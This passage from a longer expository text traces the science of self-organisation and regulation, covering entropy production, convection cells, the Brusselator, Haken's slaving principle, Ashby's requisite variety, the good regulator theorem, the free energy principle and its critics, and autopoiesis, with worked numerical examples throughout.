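Ashby's word "equilibrium" covers both the heap of cubes and the body, because both can hold steady. Keller (2009), in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, a history of self-organisation, recounts that the physiologist A. V. Hill and others distinguished the two cases early in the twentieth century. Nothing flows at thermodynamic equilibrium, whereas a system in a steady state stays the same while matter or energy flows through it.

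The difference is easiest to express with entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can observe of a system. Warm water has more entropy than the hot and cold water that went into it. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, write the change in a system's entropy as the sum of two parts:

dS = dᵢS + dₑS

The first part, dᵢS, is the entropy produced inside the system by irreversible processes such as friction, mixing, or heat flowing from hot to cold. It cannot be negative, by the second law of thermodynamics. The second part, dₑS, is the entropy that the system exchanges with its surroundings. It can be positive or negative.

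Suppose a metal rod conducts 100 joules of heat per second from a plate at 400 kelvin (127 °C) to a plate at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Heat carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Each second, 100/400 = 0.25 joules per kelvin enter at the hot end and 100/300 ≈ 0.333 leave at the cold end. The rod's own entropy stays constant, so its entropy production, the rate at which it creates entropy, must equal the difference, about 0.083 joules per kelvin per second.

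Anything in a steady state, including a healthy adult, also passes entropy to its surroundings exactly as fast as it produces it. If a system passes on more entropy than it produces, its own entropy falls and it can become more orderly. Local order is therefore compatible with the second law, but the law does not explain why order appears.

In the 1940s Ilya Prigogine, a Russian-born physical chemist in Brussels, proved that a system close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to forces, settles where its entropy production is as low as the fixed forces allow. Entropy production is the sum of each flow multiplied by the force that drives it. In the rod, the flow is 100 joules per second and the force is 1/300 − 1/400 ≈ 0.00083, which again gives 0.083.

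A block of metal in the middle of the rod, with its temperature free to change, shows why. The plates fix the total force, while the block's temperature determines how that force divides between the two halves. In convenient units, suppose the total force is 10 and the flow through each half equals the force across it. If the hot half has a force of 8 and the cold half has 2, entropy production is 8 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 68. More heat reaches the block than leaves it, so the block warms up and the two forces become more equal. At 5 and 5, the flows match and the block's temperature stops changing. Entropy production is then 25 + 25 = 50, the lowest value any division of the force can give.

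Near equilibrium, any disturbance raises entropy production, which then falls until the system is back in its steady state, much as a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Kondepudi and colleagues call thermodynamics "end-directed" because results of this kind predict the end of a process but not its path. The same is true of the marble, so anyone who thinks the marble has no goal will not be persuaded that these systems have one. Because every disturbance dies away, no new pattern can grow near equilibrium.

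Far from equilibrium, flows are no longer proportional to forces, and the theorem fails. Suppose the total force is 6, the first half of the rod still carries a flow equal to its force, and the second half carries a flow equal to the square of its force. The flows match when the forces are 4 and 2, where entropy production is 4 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 24. At 4.3 and 1.7 it is only about 23.4, but the flows do not match there, so the system does not stay. The steady state in this example happens to be stable. But the guarantee of stability has gone, and in other systems the steady state does become unstable. (A later hypothesis, that systems far from equilibrium maximise their entropy production, has exceptions as well.)

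### Convection cells

When a flame warms a shallow layer of water from below, heat first moves upwards by conduction, from molecule to molecule, while the water as a whole stays still. If the bottom becomes hot enough relative to the top, this still state becomes unstable. Water rises in some places and sinks in others, dividing the layer into regular cells about as wide as the layer is deep.

The instability is a contest between buoyancy and losses. Suppose that a small parcel of warm water near the bottom drifts upwards by chance. Its new surroundings are cooler and denser, so buoyancy pushes it further up, which is positive feedback. Meanwhile, friction with the surrounding water slows it down and its extra heat leaks away. The Rayleigh number compares the two sides:

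Ra = gαΔTd³ / (νκ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is how much the liquid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference between bottom and top, and d is the depth. The losses are in the denominator, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density and κ is the rate at which heat spreads. In a layer between two solid plates, the still state becomes unstable when Ra exceeds about 1,708. Water at 20 °C in a layer 5 millimetres deep reaches this threshold at a temperature difference of about 1 °C. Ra grows with the cube of the depth, so a layer 10 millimetres deep needs only about an eighth of that difference.

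Below the threshold, chance movements die out. Above it, Kondepudi and colleagues explain, one kind of fluctuation grows instead of fading, and it carries the system to a new state. The mechanism of growth is inside the liquid, but which fluctuation grows depends partly on conditions at the boundary, such as the shape of the dish. (The famous hexagons that Henri Bénard photographed in 1900 owed more to surface tension than to buoyancy, because the top of the layer was open to the air. Between plates, the usual pattern is a row of parallel rolls.)

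A roll can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. The equations are the same for both directions, but each roll has to turn in one of them. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and the rule x′ = x − x³ from the opening section is a simple model of it. If x is the speed of the roll, with positive values for clockwise, then 0 is the unstable still state, and the attractors at 1 and −1 are clockwise and anticlockwise turning.

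The convection rolls constrain the motion of individual molecules very little. At room temperature, a water molecule moves at hundreds of metres per second, while a roll moves at a fraction of a millimetre per second. No molecule contains anything that corresponds to a roll, yet the rolls come back if someone stirs the water. They stop when the flame goes out. The rolls carry more heat than conduction did, so the layer's entropy production is higher with them than without them.

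### The Brusselator

In 1967, Prigogine and his student Grégoire Nicolis argued that chemical reactions could produce such patterns without any moving fluid. According to Keller, they started from a model that Alan Turing had published in 1952 to explain how an embryo gets its form. They called both the model's patterns and those in heated liquids "dissipative structures", meaning ordered patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through them. Unlike a convection cell, a snowflake or an oil drop can keep its form without such a flow. The word "self-organizing" appeared on the paper's second page, in quotation marks, almost as an aside.

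A year later, Prigogine and René Lefever published a simpler model, which others named the Brusselator after their city. It has two substances, X and Y, with concentrations x and y:

x′ = A − (B + 1)x + x²y
y′ = Bx − x²y

An outside supply adds X at the rate A. X leaves at the rate x and turns into Y at the rate Bx. Two molecules of X and one of Y react to form three of X at the rate x²y, so X speeds up its own production while Y is available.

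Both concentrations are steady when x = A and y = B/A. Near that point, an excess of X amplifies itself at the rate B − 1, while a deviation in Y decays at the rate A². The steady state is unstable when the growth is faster than the decay, that is, when B is greater than 1 + A². With A = 1 and B = 3, the steady state is x = 1 and y = 3, and it is unstable because B is greater than 1 + A² = 2. Small deviations spiral outwards, growing nearly fortyfold on each turn.

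They do not grow for ever, because a surge in X uses up Y. Most of the time, x is below 1 and Y slowly accumulates until y reaches about 4.7. X then multiplies rapidly and x rises to about 3.75, which brings y down to about 0.85. With little Y left, x falls to about 0.37 and Y begins to accumulate again. The cycle takes about 7.2 units of time.

This cycle is an attractor, and its basin includes every starting point with positive concentrations except the steady state. If someone adds X or removes Y, the concentrations return to the same cycle, and one turn of the cycle reduces a small deviation to less than a thousandth of its size. Only the timing does not recover, so a disturbed Brusselator runs permanently ahead of or behind an undisturbed one. The Brusselator returns to its cycle without a sensor, a set point or a component that compares the two.

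Adding the two equations gives x′ + y′ = A − x. Over a complete cycle, x and y return to their starting values, so A − x must average zero and the average of x equals A, which is exactly 1 here. If the supply A rises by 10 per cent, the average of x also rises by 10 per cent because nothing compensates, whereas a healthy body that receives 10 per cent more sugar largely offsets the increase. The system therefore does not regulate x, though an observer who recorded only the averages could easily conclude that it had a set point of 1.

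If the substances can also spread through a dish, they can form patterns in space, as Turing had found. Suppose A = 1 and B = 1.8, so that a well-stirred mixture would stay steady, and Y spreads 16 times as fast as X. The uniform state is unstable if B exceeds (1 + A/4)², which is about 1.56, so the mixture separates into regions with more X and regions with less. Where X is slightly more plentiful, it uses up Y, and more Y flows in from the surrounding area. This increases X there and reduces it further away. Diffusion normally evens out differences, but here it increases the difference in X between regions.

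No real reaction works exactly like this, because three molecules rarely collide at once. But Soviet chemists had already found the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a mixture changes colour rhythmically and forms moving rings and spirals in a shallow dish. In 1970, Keller and Lee Segel applied a model like Turing's to slime mould cells, which live separately while they have food and gather when it runs out.

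### How many parts come to follow a few variables

Hermann Haken, a physicist in Stuttgart who worked on lasers, explained why a few variables, like the two in the Brusselator, can be enough to describe a system with as many molecules as a heated dish of water. He gave the name synergetics to the study of how the many parts of such systems cooperate. His book *Synergetics* appeared in 1977, the year Prigogine won the Nobel Prize and published *Self-Organization in Nonequilibrium Systems* with Nicolis. Keller finds that the two books cover much the same mathematics.

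Haken called his explanation the slaving principle. It applies when some variables change much faster than others, as in this pair:

u′ = 0.1u − uv
v′ = −10v + u²

If u stayed constant, v would settle at u²/10, and it would cover most of the distance within a fifth of a unit of time. In fact u changes, but so slowly that v keeps up with it. Once v has caught up, it is never more than about 2 per cent away from u²/10. We can therefore replace v by u²/10 in the first equation, which gives

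u′ = 0.1(u − u³).

This is the rule x′ = x − x³ again, at a tenth of the speed, so u settles at 1 or −1, and v settles at 0.1 either way. Suppose u starts at 0.01 and v at 1. Then v falls below 0.01 within half a unit of time, but u takes about 54 units to reach 0.9. For nearly all of that time, v can be calculated from u.

The number of fast variables makes little difference. If a thousand variables replace v, and each fades at the rate 10 and gets a thousandth of the push u², each soon follows u, and together they act on u exactly as v did. The system now has 1,001 variables, but after a moment a single number, u, describes its state. Haken called a slow variable of this kind an order parameter.

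The name "slaving" is misleading, because the fast variables also influence the slow variable, u. Without them, u would grow without limit, so they set the value at which it stops. In a laser, the slow variable is the strength of the light wave. Each atom emits light in step with the wave around it, and the wave exists only because the atoms emit. The atoms stay in step even though none of them stores the pattern and no part of the laser controls the rest.

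The principle depends on the gap in speed. If v fades at the rate 0.1 instead of 10, it no longer keeps up with u. The pair then spirals in towards its resting point, and describing it takes both numbers. A large gap is easiest to find just past a threshold such as the critical Rayleigh number, where one pattern has only just begun to grow, and so grows slowly, while all the others still die out quickly. Much further past the threshold, many patterns grow at once, and one variable can no longer describe the liquid. The slaving principle therefore explains how order starts better than it explains systems such as cells, which are far from equilibrium and full of different processes.

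### Patterns that cannot find their own supply

Kondepudi and colleagues describe dissipative structures as self-healing and regard organisms as complicated examples of them. They consider machines different in kind, because a machine gets its function from a designer or user and the entropy it produces is waste, whereas the processes that produce entropy in a dissipative structure also maintain it. This answers part of Jonas's complaint about cybernetics, because a convection cell, unlike a torpedo, stops existing when its activity stops.

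Others thought the likeness to organisms was too loose. In a 1971 paper on the origin of life, the chemist Manfred Eigen distinguished order in space from what he called functional order. Rolls and rings are orderly in space, but life needed a great variety of molecules that help make one another.

Keller's objection concerns the word "stability". The biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote in 1995 that attractors are the ultimate source of homeostasis. But the mathematics of attractors usually deals with small changes in a few well-defined quantities. Physiologists and engineers also want to know whether a system keeps working when it loses a part or when its surroundings change in unforeseen ways. Keller notes that Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" because the equilibria and steady states of physics did not cover what he saw in animals.

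In the Brusselator, the concentrations x and y recover from almost any disturbance, but A and B are constants in the equations, which x and y cannot change. If B falls from 3 to 1.5, the oscillation dies away. If the supply stops altogether, so does the reaction, as happens in a sealed flask of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture once the ingredients are used up. A hurricane is also a dissipative structure, and it draws its energy from warm seawater. But it goes mostly where the surrounding winds carry it, and it breaks up if they carry it over land. A convection cell over a failing flame just turns more slowly until it stops, whereas a bacterium whose sugar is running out can swim towards more.

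## 1956 to now: does staying stable require a model of the world?

A bacterium, unlike a convection cell, can change what it does when its supplies run low. To hold a variable steady, a system usually needs different responses for different conditions. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) worked out how many responses it needs. In 1970 he argued that it also needs a model of whatever it regulates.

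### Requisite variety

Ashby judged a regulator by how little anyone can learn about outside disturbances from the variable it protects. If two water-baths are left for a day in the same draughty laboratory, and one temperature record shows every draught while the other is flat, the bath with the flat record is better regulated. Likewise, passengers in an aircraft with a good automatic pilot cannot feel whether it is gusty outside.

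A tortoise's shell protects it passively, because a peck, a bite and a fall all have the same negligible effect on the flesh inside. A fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with the right parry. The law of requisite variety limits how much protection parrying can give.

For example, suppose the weather alone would change a room's temperature by −3, −1, +1 or +3 degrees, and a device can either add or remove 2 degrees.

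| Change due to the weather | Result if the device heats | Result if the device cools |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −5 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 |
| +1 | +3 | −1 |
| +3 | +5 | +1 |

A device that always heats, or always cools, leaves four different outcomes. The best policy is to heat in the two colder kinds of weather and cool in the two warmer ones, which leaves two outcomes, −1 and +1. No policy can leave only one, because no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome in only one kind of weather, and two responses can produce it in at most two of the four.

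By the same reasoning, r disturbances met by c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. In Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety". He usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Here the disturbances have 2 bits of variety and the responses have 1, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcomes.

This depends on each response giving different outcomes for different disturbances. If up to k disturbances can lead to the same outcome under one response, the minimum falls to r/(kc). A shell lowers the minimum in this way, because it makes many disturbances lead to the same outcome.

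A device needs enough responses, and it must also match each one to the right disturbance. A device that cooled in cold weather and heated in warm weather would have the same two responses as the good one, but would leave the room at −5, −3, +3 or +5.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, examined that match between responses and disturbances in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

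Their theorem involves a set S of states of the system being regulated, a set R of responses by the regulator, and a set Z of outcomes. In the room, these are the weather, heating or cooling, and the resulting temperature. Each combination of state and response determines one outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator is defined by how likely it is to give each response in each state. It is optimal if no other regulator could achieve a lower H(Z), the entropy or uncertainty of the outcomes.

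The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators always respond the same way to a given state of the system, so there is a mapping h from S to R, with r = h(s).

The proof works by showing that mixed responses do harm. If the four kinds of weather are equally likely, the good policy above gives two equally likely outcomes, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the device instead cools on half of the coldest days, the outcome −5 occurs an eighth of the time, −1 three eighths and +1 half, and H(Z) rises to about 1.41 bits. In general, if a regulator gives two responses in the same state and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower H(Z) by dropping the response whose outcome is rarer overall, so it was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of them doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a mapping from each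 state to a single response.

The proof establishes much less than the title claims. A mapping can leave out almost everything about the states. In the room, h only separates colder weather from warmer. If one response were best in all weather, h would be constant, and a device that never changed its response would count as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby also admitted that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, and called these "unnecessarily complex".

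A regulator can keep the entropy of its outcomes low and still fail. Conant and Ashby began with Sommerhoff's account of regulation, in which success means reaching one of a set of good outcomes, such as a hunter's shot hitting the pheasant. They then switched to entropy, partly because it works even when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, like the species in a trawler's net. But entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, not how good they are, so a device that always leaves a room at 50 °C has an outcome entropy, H(Z), of zero.

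They had better evidence that some animals respond to more than their errors. If someone blows ice-cold air at a cow, its brain temperature rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin respond before the blood has cooled. The cow does better than a regulator that waits for an error, which can never be perfect because the error has to happen first. But a nerve running from the skin to the muscles could produce the same result, and few people would call such a nerve a model of the world.

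### What a regulator has to remember

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objected that the 1970 proof gives the regulator the state of the system directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. In his repaired version, the regulator receives only evidence about the state and is judged by how good the outcomes are rather than by their entropy.

Given some evidence, each possible state has a certain probability. If two pieces of evidence give the same probabilities, the same response is best for both, and a regulator that treated them differently would be more complicated than necessary. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it worked out the probabilities and then discarded the evidence. A fixed table of responses could produce the same behaviour without calculating any probabilities.

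In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proved a similar result for regulators that minimise entropy, even when chance also affects the outcome. He stresses that all these theorems are about behaviour. They restrict which responses go with which inputs, but not how the regulator produces those responses.

Wentworth's second repair does apply to the regulator's internal state. The regulator receives information in two stages and has to store something between them, like someone who looks at the sky in the morning and leaves a note for a friend who must make a decision in the afternoon. If the only possible decision is whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10 per cent, the note need not distinguish a 20 per cent chance from a 60 per cent one. If the friend might instead have to decide whether to cancel a picnic, which is worthwhile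 above 50 per cent, the note must distinguish them. If any threshold might come up, the note must record the chance of rain itself, and if it must also be as short as possible, it will record nothing else about the sky.

Wentworth proved this in general. If the later decisions are varied enough, and the regulator is optimal and stores as little as possible, then what it stores must correspond one to one with the probabilities that the early evidence supports. This is a model in a much more ordinary sense than Conant and Ashby's.

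The conditions are demanding, though. Animals are rarely optimal and may store more than they need. The result also does not apply to a regulator that acts only on its present input. A reader commenting on Harwood's article objected that a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its user sets "without modelling or learning anything".

### What a thermostat can be said to believe

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that does cover the thermostat. They say a system has a model if an observer can treat its states as beliefs about its surroundings, and those beliefs change as they should with new evidence.

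Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute while its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C, and the aim is to keep the room within those limits. Starting with the heater on at 19 °C, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. All four are acceptable, and the system never leaves them.

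The heater is on only at 19 or 20 °C and off only at 20 or 21 °C, so an observer can treat each state as the belief that the room is at one of its two temperatures. These beliefs also change correctly. If the heater is on and the belief is true, the room must be at 20 or 21 °C a minute later. If the sensor then reads 21 °C, the heater goes off, and the new belief is "20 or 21", which is true. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21 °C, but Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become vaguer, as long as they never rule out something that the evidence leaves possible.

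Let x be the state of the regulator and y the state of its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call a regulator good if there is a non-empty set of acceptable pairs (x, y) that the system never leaves. The belief assigned to x is then the set of all y paired with x in that set. They proved that a set of pairs meets these conditions exactly when the beliefs obtained from it change consistently and imply that the goal is being met. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, even if the regulator is neither optimal nor simple.

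The theorem also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief that the world is in a state where the door stays put and will continue to do so. Virgo and colleagues regard this interpretation as trivial. They put a detective at the other extreme, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. The thermostat, with two beliefs, is much nearer the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure how far a system is from trivial, so their theorem cannot distinguish systems that rely on a model from those that an observer can merely describe as having one.

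They also acknowledge that the observer decides where the regulator ends and its surroundings begin, which states are acceptable, and which set of pairs to use. This dependence on the observer limits the result less than it limited the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, in which the observer could invent an environment to suit any deterministic behaviour. Here the beliefs can be about the surroundings in which the regulator actually succeeds.

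### The free energy principle

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has made a broader claim, which began as a theory of the brain and grew into a theory of anything that persists. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) describes it as a proposal that living things maintain homeostasis by minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

The argument starts from the fact that a living body is nearly always in a small part of the range of states its matter could be in. For example, living people commonly have a core temperature of 37 °C but rarely one of 30 °C. The surprise of an observation is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is its probability. An observation with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of about 4.6 nats, whether or not anyone feels surprised. A system that persists spends its time in its usual states, so its surprise is usually low.

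So far this only puts persistence into other words. McCulloch, who accepts the principle and built an artificial neural network on it, writes in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) that this part of the argument "follows from tautology".

The theory gets more content from asking how a system could keep its surprise low. Calculating surprise directly would mean adding up every way in which the observation could have come about, which is rarely practical. Free energy is easier to calculate:

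F = −ln p(b) + D(q, p)

Here b is the observation, and q is the system's current belief about what caused it. D measures how far q is from p, the belief that Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence) would give. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when q equals p.

Suppose an animal's surroundings have a prior probability of 0.9 of being warm and 0.1 of being cold. Its skin sends a nerve signal with probability 0.1 if they are warm and 0.8 if they are cold. The overall probability of the signal is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so when it arrives, its surprise is −ln 0.17 ≈ 1.77 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the surroundings are warm then falls from 0.9 to 0.09/0.17 ≈ 0.53.

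If q now stands for the probability that the animal gives to warmth, its free energy is

F = q ln(q/0.09) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.08).

| Belief that it is warm | Free energy in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (unchanged) | 2.09 |
| 0.7 | 1.83 |
| 0.53 (correct) | 1.77 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 |

The formula does not contain the overall probability, 0.17. A system that adjusted q until F stopped falling would therefore reach the correct belief without calculating how surprising the signal was.

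The animal cannot bring free energy below 1.77 nats by changing its belief, but it can by acting. If it walks into the sun and the signal stops, its new observation, no signal, has a probability of 0.83 and a surprise of only 0.19 nats. Supporters of the theory call this combination of perception and action "active inference".

Experiments could test whether an animal works like this. The free energy principle itself is far more general. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) says that anything that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium can be interpreted as carrying out a basic kind of Bayesian inference.

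Friston uses the Markov blanket, an idea from statistics, to define what counts as a thing. A third group of variables, sensory and active, separates the variables inside the thing from those outside it. This group is a Markov blanket if, once you know the values of its variables, the inside gives no further information about the outside. A cell's membrane is the usual example, but a blanket need not be a physical surface.

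The argument then has two steps. In the first, Friston splits the motion of a system in a steady state into a part that moves towards less surprising states and a part that circulates among equally surprising ones. A simple example of the first part is a body temperature that random jolts disturb and feedback pulls back towards 37 °C, at a rate proportional to the deviation. In the long run the temperature follows a bell curve around 37 °C, and its surprise grows with the square of the deviation. Moving towards lower surprise at a rate proportional to the slope is then the same as moving back towards 37 °C at a rate proportional to the deviation, so minimising surprise here is negative feedback. The same equation fits a jostled compass needle, although the principle, like Heylighen's definition of a goal, is meant only for systems away from equilibrium.

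The second step pairs each state of the blanket with an average state of the inside and a set of probabilities for the outside. The average inner state can therefore stand for those probabilities, as "on" stood for "19 or 20" in the thermostat. As the blanket changes, the average inner state changes as if it were revising a belief about the outside.

### Objections to the mathematics

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the principle had used two different definitions of a Markov blanket. One is the statistical definition above, and the other is a causal definition under which the inside and the outside do not act on each other directly. Biehl and colleagues gave examples of systems that meet each definition without meeting the other.

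The reason is that a blanket's present state does not record its past. Suppose a room's sensor reads 20 °C now but read 10 °C for most of the night. The boiler and the walls affect each other only through the sensor and the radiator. Someone who knows the sensor's present reading and the radiator's present heat can still learn something about the walls from the boiler's fuel gauge. If the tank is nearly empty, the night was cold and the walls are probably still cold.

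Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of a 2013 paper by Friston, and found a gap in the step that follows it. The paper argues there that because the difference between the system's belief and the correct one does not change, there is no difference. But a difference can be constant without being zero, as with a clock that is always ten minutes slow. Their critique does not affect models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy, and they did not claim that the general idea was worthless.

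Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that "none confound the FEP". They explained that the principle applies only to systems that meet both definitions, which the early papers had failed to make explicit. This deals with the counterexamples to the definitions, but it also narrows the principle, by an amount that depends on how many systems meet both.

Possibly very few systems meet the free energy principle's conditions. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied the simplest suitable systems, with weak links, random noise, and effects proportional to their causes. In most of them, exact Markov blankets appeared only for special combinations of link strengths. The principle also requires that the circulating part of the motion not cross the blanket. In its strictest form, this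 requirement forced the remaining links between groups of variables to be equally strong in both directions, and removed the direct link from the senses to the interior. Animals and their surroundings seldom affect each other so evenly. Aguilera and colleagues expected the conditions to be no easier to meet in more complicated systems, but did not prove it.

Their other objection applies even to systems that pass. The argument for the principle concerns how a system moves on average, given the present state of its blanket. Suppose a room warms through 20 °C every morning at one degree an hour and cools through it every evening at the same rate. Its average rate of change at 20 °C is zero, although the temperature is never steady there. To predict what the room will do next, you need to know whether it is morning or evening, and the average leaves that out. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues,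 a variable that followed the average drifted away from the one it was supposed to describe.

Supporters conceded some points. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that the earlier equations were ambiguous, but argued that the critique had misread how surprise and free energy behave at their lowest points. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that the calculations at issue were largely correct and that the usual version of the principle does not suit certain simple systems. He suggested that the principle would apply more widely if it described whole paths through time instead of states at one moment.

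This was a conjecture, and its foundations were still being worked out two years later. Da Costa tries to supply them in the thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), and recalls learning that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without a rigorous basis. Virgo and colleagues arrived at their theorem partly by trying to remove the approximations from one of Friston's arguments, but they do not know whether the two are related in any precise way.

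### Description, mechanism and goal

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that an observer can describe a self-maintaining system as inferring the state of its surroundings. The second, stronger claim is that something inside the system actually carries out the inference. The third is that the inference explains why the system has its goal.

The first claim has been proved for every good regulator in the sense of Virgo and colleagues, but the argument for it in Friston's more general setting is disputed. Even where the claim holds, a description may reveal as much about the person giving it as about the system. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made this objection to Markov blankets in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A scientist who builds a statistical model of an animal can find a blanket in the model and use it to decide which variables to ignore. But the mathematics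 does not justify treating the blanket as a real boundary between the animal and the world. Another scientist who chose different variables for the same animal could find the blanket somewhere else.

The second claim needs evidence from inside the system, or at least from well-chosen experiments. In their usual surroundings, the animal in the example may behave identically to one with a simple reflex that makes it walk into the sun whenever its skin sends the signal. But if both spend a season in a place that is cold half the time, an animal that follows Bayes' rule will come to put the probability of warmth after a signal at 0.11 instead of 0.53, while the simple reflex will stay the same. A reflex that grows stronger with use could imitate this change, so one experiment would not be enough, but the question is an ordinary scientific one.

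Friston treats the principle as mathematics, which no experiment is supposed to refute. Kearney contrasts this with active inference, a theory of how brains work that experiments could refute. This division is reasonable, but it means that the principle's success is not evidence for active inference. Kearney adds that some researchers think even active inference can't be tested, because its predictions are too similar to those of other theories. Friston and colleagues call the principle on its own "just a theoretical exercise", which becomes more interesting when someone writes down a particular model and builds a system from it.

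The third claim is the weakest. In the example, the animal seeks warmth because its prior probability for warmth is 0.9. If the prior is 0.9 for cold instead, the signal has a surprise of 0.31 nats and its absence has a surprise of 1.31, so the same procedure will keep the animal in the cold. The prior plays the same role as the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward, and something still has to supply it. In an engineered system, the engineer does. For natural systems, Friston and colleagues derive the goal states from how often the system is in each state at steady state. The animal then seeks warmth because it is usually warm, and it is usually warm because it seeks warmth. That may well be true, but the same account would fit an animal that was usually cold equally well.

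Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer also object to the steady state in *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022). They argue that what living things do over their history changes what they are and what matters to them, while the principle starts from a fixed set of possible states with fixed probabilities. A caterpillar that kept to its usual states would never become a moth. Sakthivadivel's version might account for the caterpillar, since the whole path from egg to moth is common for its species, but it would still take the probabilities of the paths as given.

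Virgo and colleagues mention another possible source for the goal. Their theorem works for any set of acceptable states an observer chooses, and that set could be all the states in which the system still exists. This choice would fit the theory of autopoiesis, which holds that living things are systems that continually produce themselves. By this criterion, as by Jonas's, keeping warm would be the body's own goal, but keeping the room at a certain temperature would not be the thermostat's own goal.

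## 1972 to now: systems that produce and maintain themselves

A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down within hours or days, and it stays alive only because it keeps making replacements. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made this the defining feature of living things. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making".

Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce and destroy components. The components must continually regenerate the network that produces them, and must also make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, which holds together the molecules the reactions need.

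In 1974, Maturana and Varela worked with Ricardo Uribe to simulate a simple case on a grid. A catalyst turned pairs of substrate particles into "links", which joined into chains. Sometimes a chain closed into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate could pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst could not. When a link in the ring fell apart, a spare link drifting about inside could fill the gap before the catalyst escaped. None of the particles contained a plan of the ring. (When Varela and Barry McMullin rebuilt the program in the 1990s, they found that it had relied on an unpublished rule, which kept spare links near the ring from joining one another.)

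### From no purpose to purpose

Maturana and Varela at first denied that autopoiesis involved purpose, which they held exists only in an observer's description of a living system. A spare link fills a gap in the ring because of where it is and what is next to it. Only an observer who has seen the ring both whole and broken would call this a repair.

Varela later took the opposite view. In a paper published the year after his death, he and Weber argue that an organism has purposes of its own because it produces itself. They start from Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 called organisms "natural purposes". In an organism, Kant wrote, each part exists through the others and for their sake, so the whole is both cause and effect of itself. But Kant thought this was only how human minds have to think about organisms, and he doubted that a new Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical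 laws. Weber and Varela reply that research on self-organisation has since shown how parts can produce one another by ordinary causes.

This shows that self-production is real, but not that it is purposive. To argue that it is purposive, they rely on Jonas's point that an organism has to keep going to exist, and conclude that its basic purpose is to maintain itself. Its surroundings then have meaning in relation to that purpose. Sucrose, for example, is food only because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going.

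Weber and Varela's evidence that a bacterium has a point of view is our own experience of wanting to live, which they think lets us recognise the same striving in other organisms. This is weak evidence, because people also see striving in animated shapes that chase one another. The account also fits multicellular organisms less well than cells. Weber and Varela deny that a multicellular animal is itself an autopoietic unit and say that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system, an explanation that leaves out plants because they have no nervous system.

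### Alive, but no better or worse off

Varela's later approach became part of enactivism, which studies minds as the activity of living bodies. *Living systems*, a critique of this school, names Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo as its leading members. In 2005, Di Paolo pointed out a gap in the argument from self-production to purpose.

Autopoiesis, or self-production, separates life from death, but it gives no sense in which a living thing can be doing well or badly. Suppose two bacteria each have enough fuel for ten minutes. One is in fresh sugar and its reserves are growing, while the other's are shrinking. Both are producing themselves, so the definition does not distinguish them until one dies.

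Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether its state is heading towards the limits of survival, and acts to turn it away from them. A bacterium does this when it changes direction as its reserves shrink. A dormant bacterial spore can survive boiling, but it isn't adaptive because it does nothing different when its conditions get worse.

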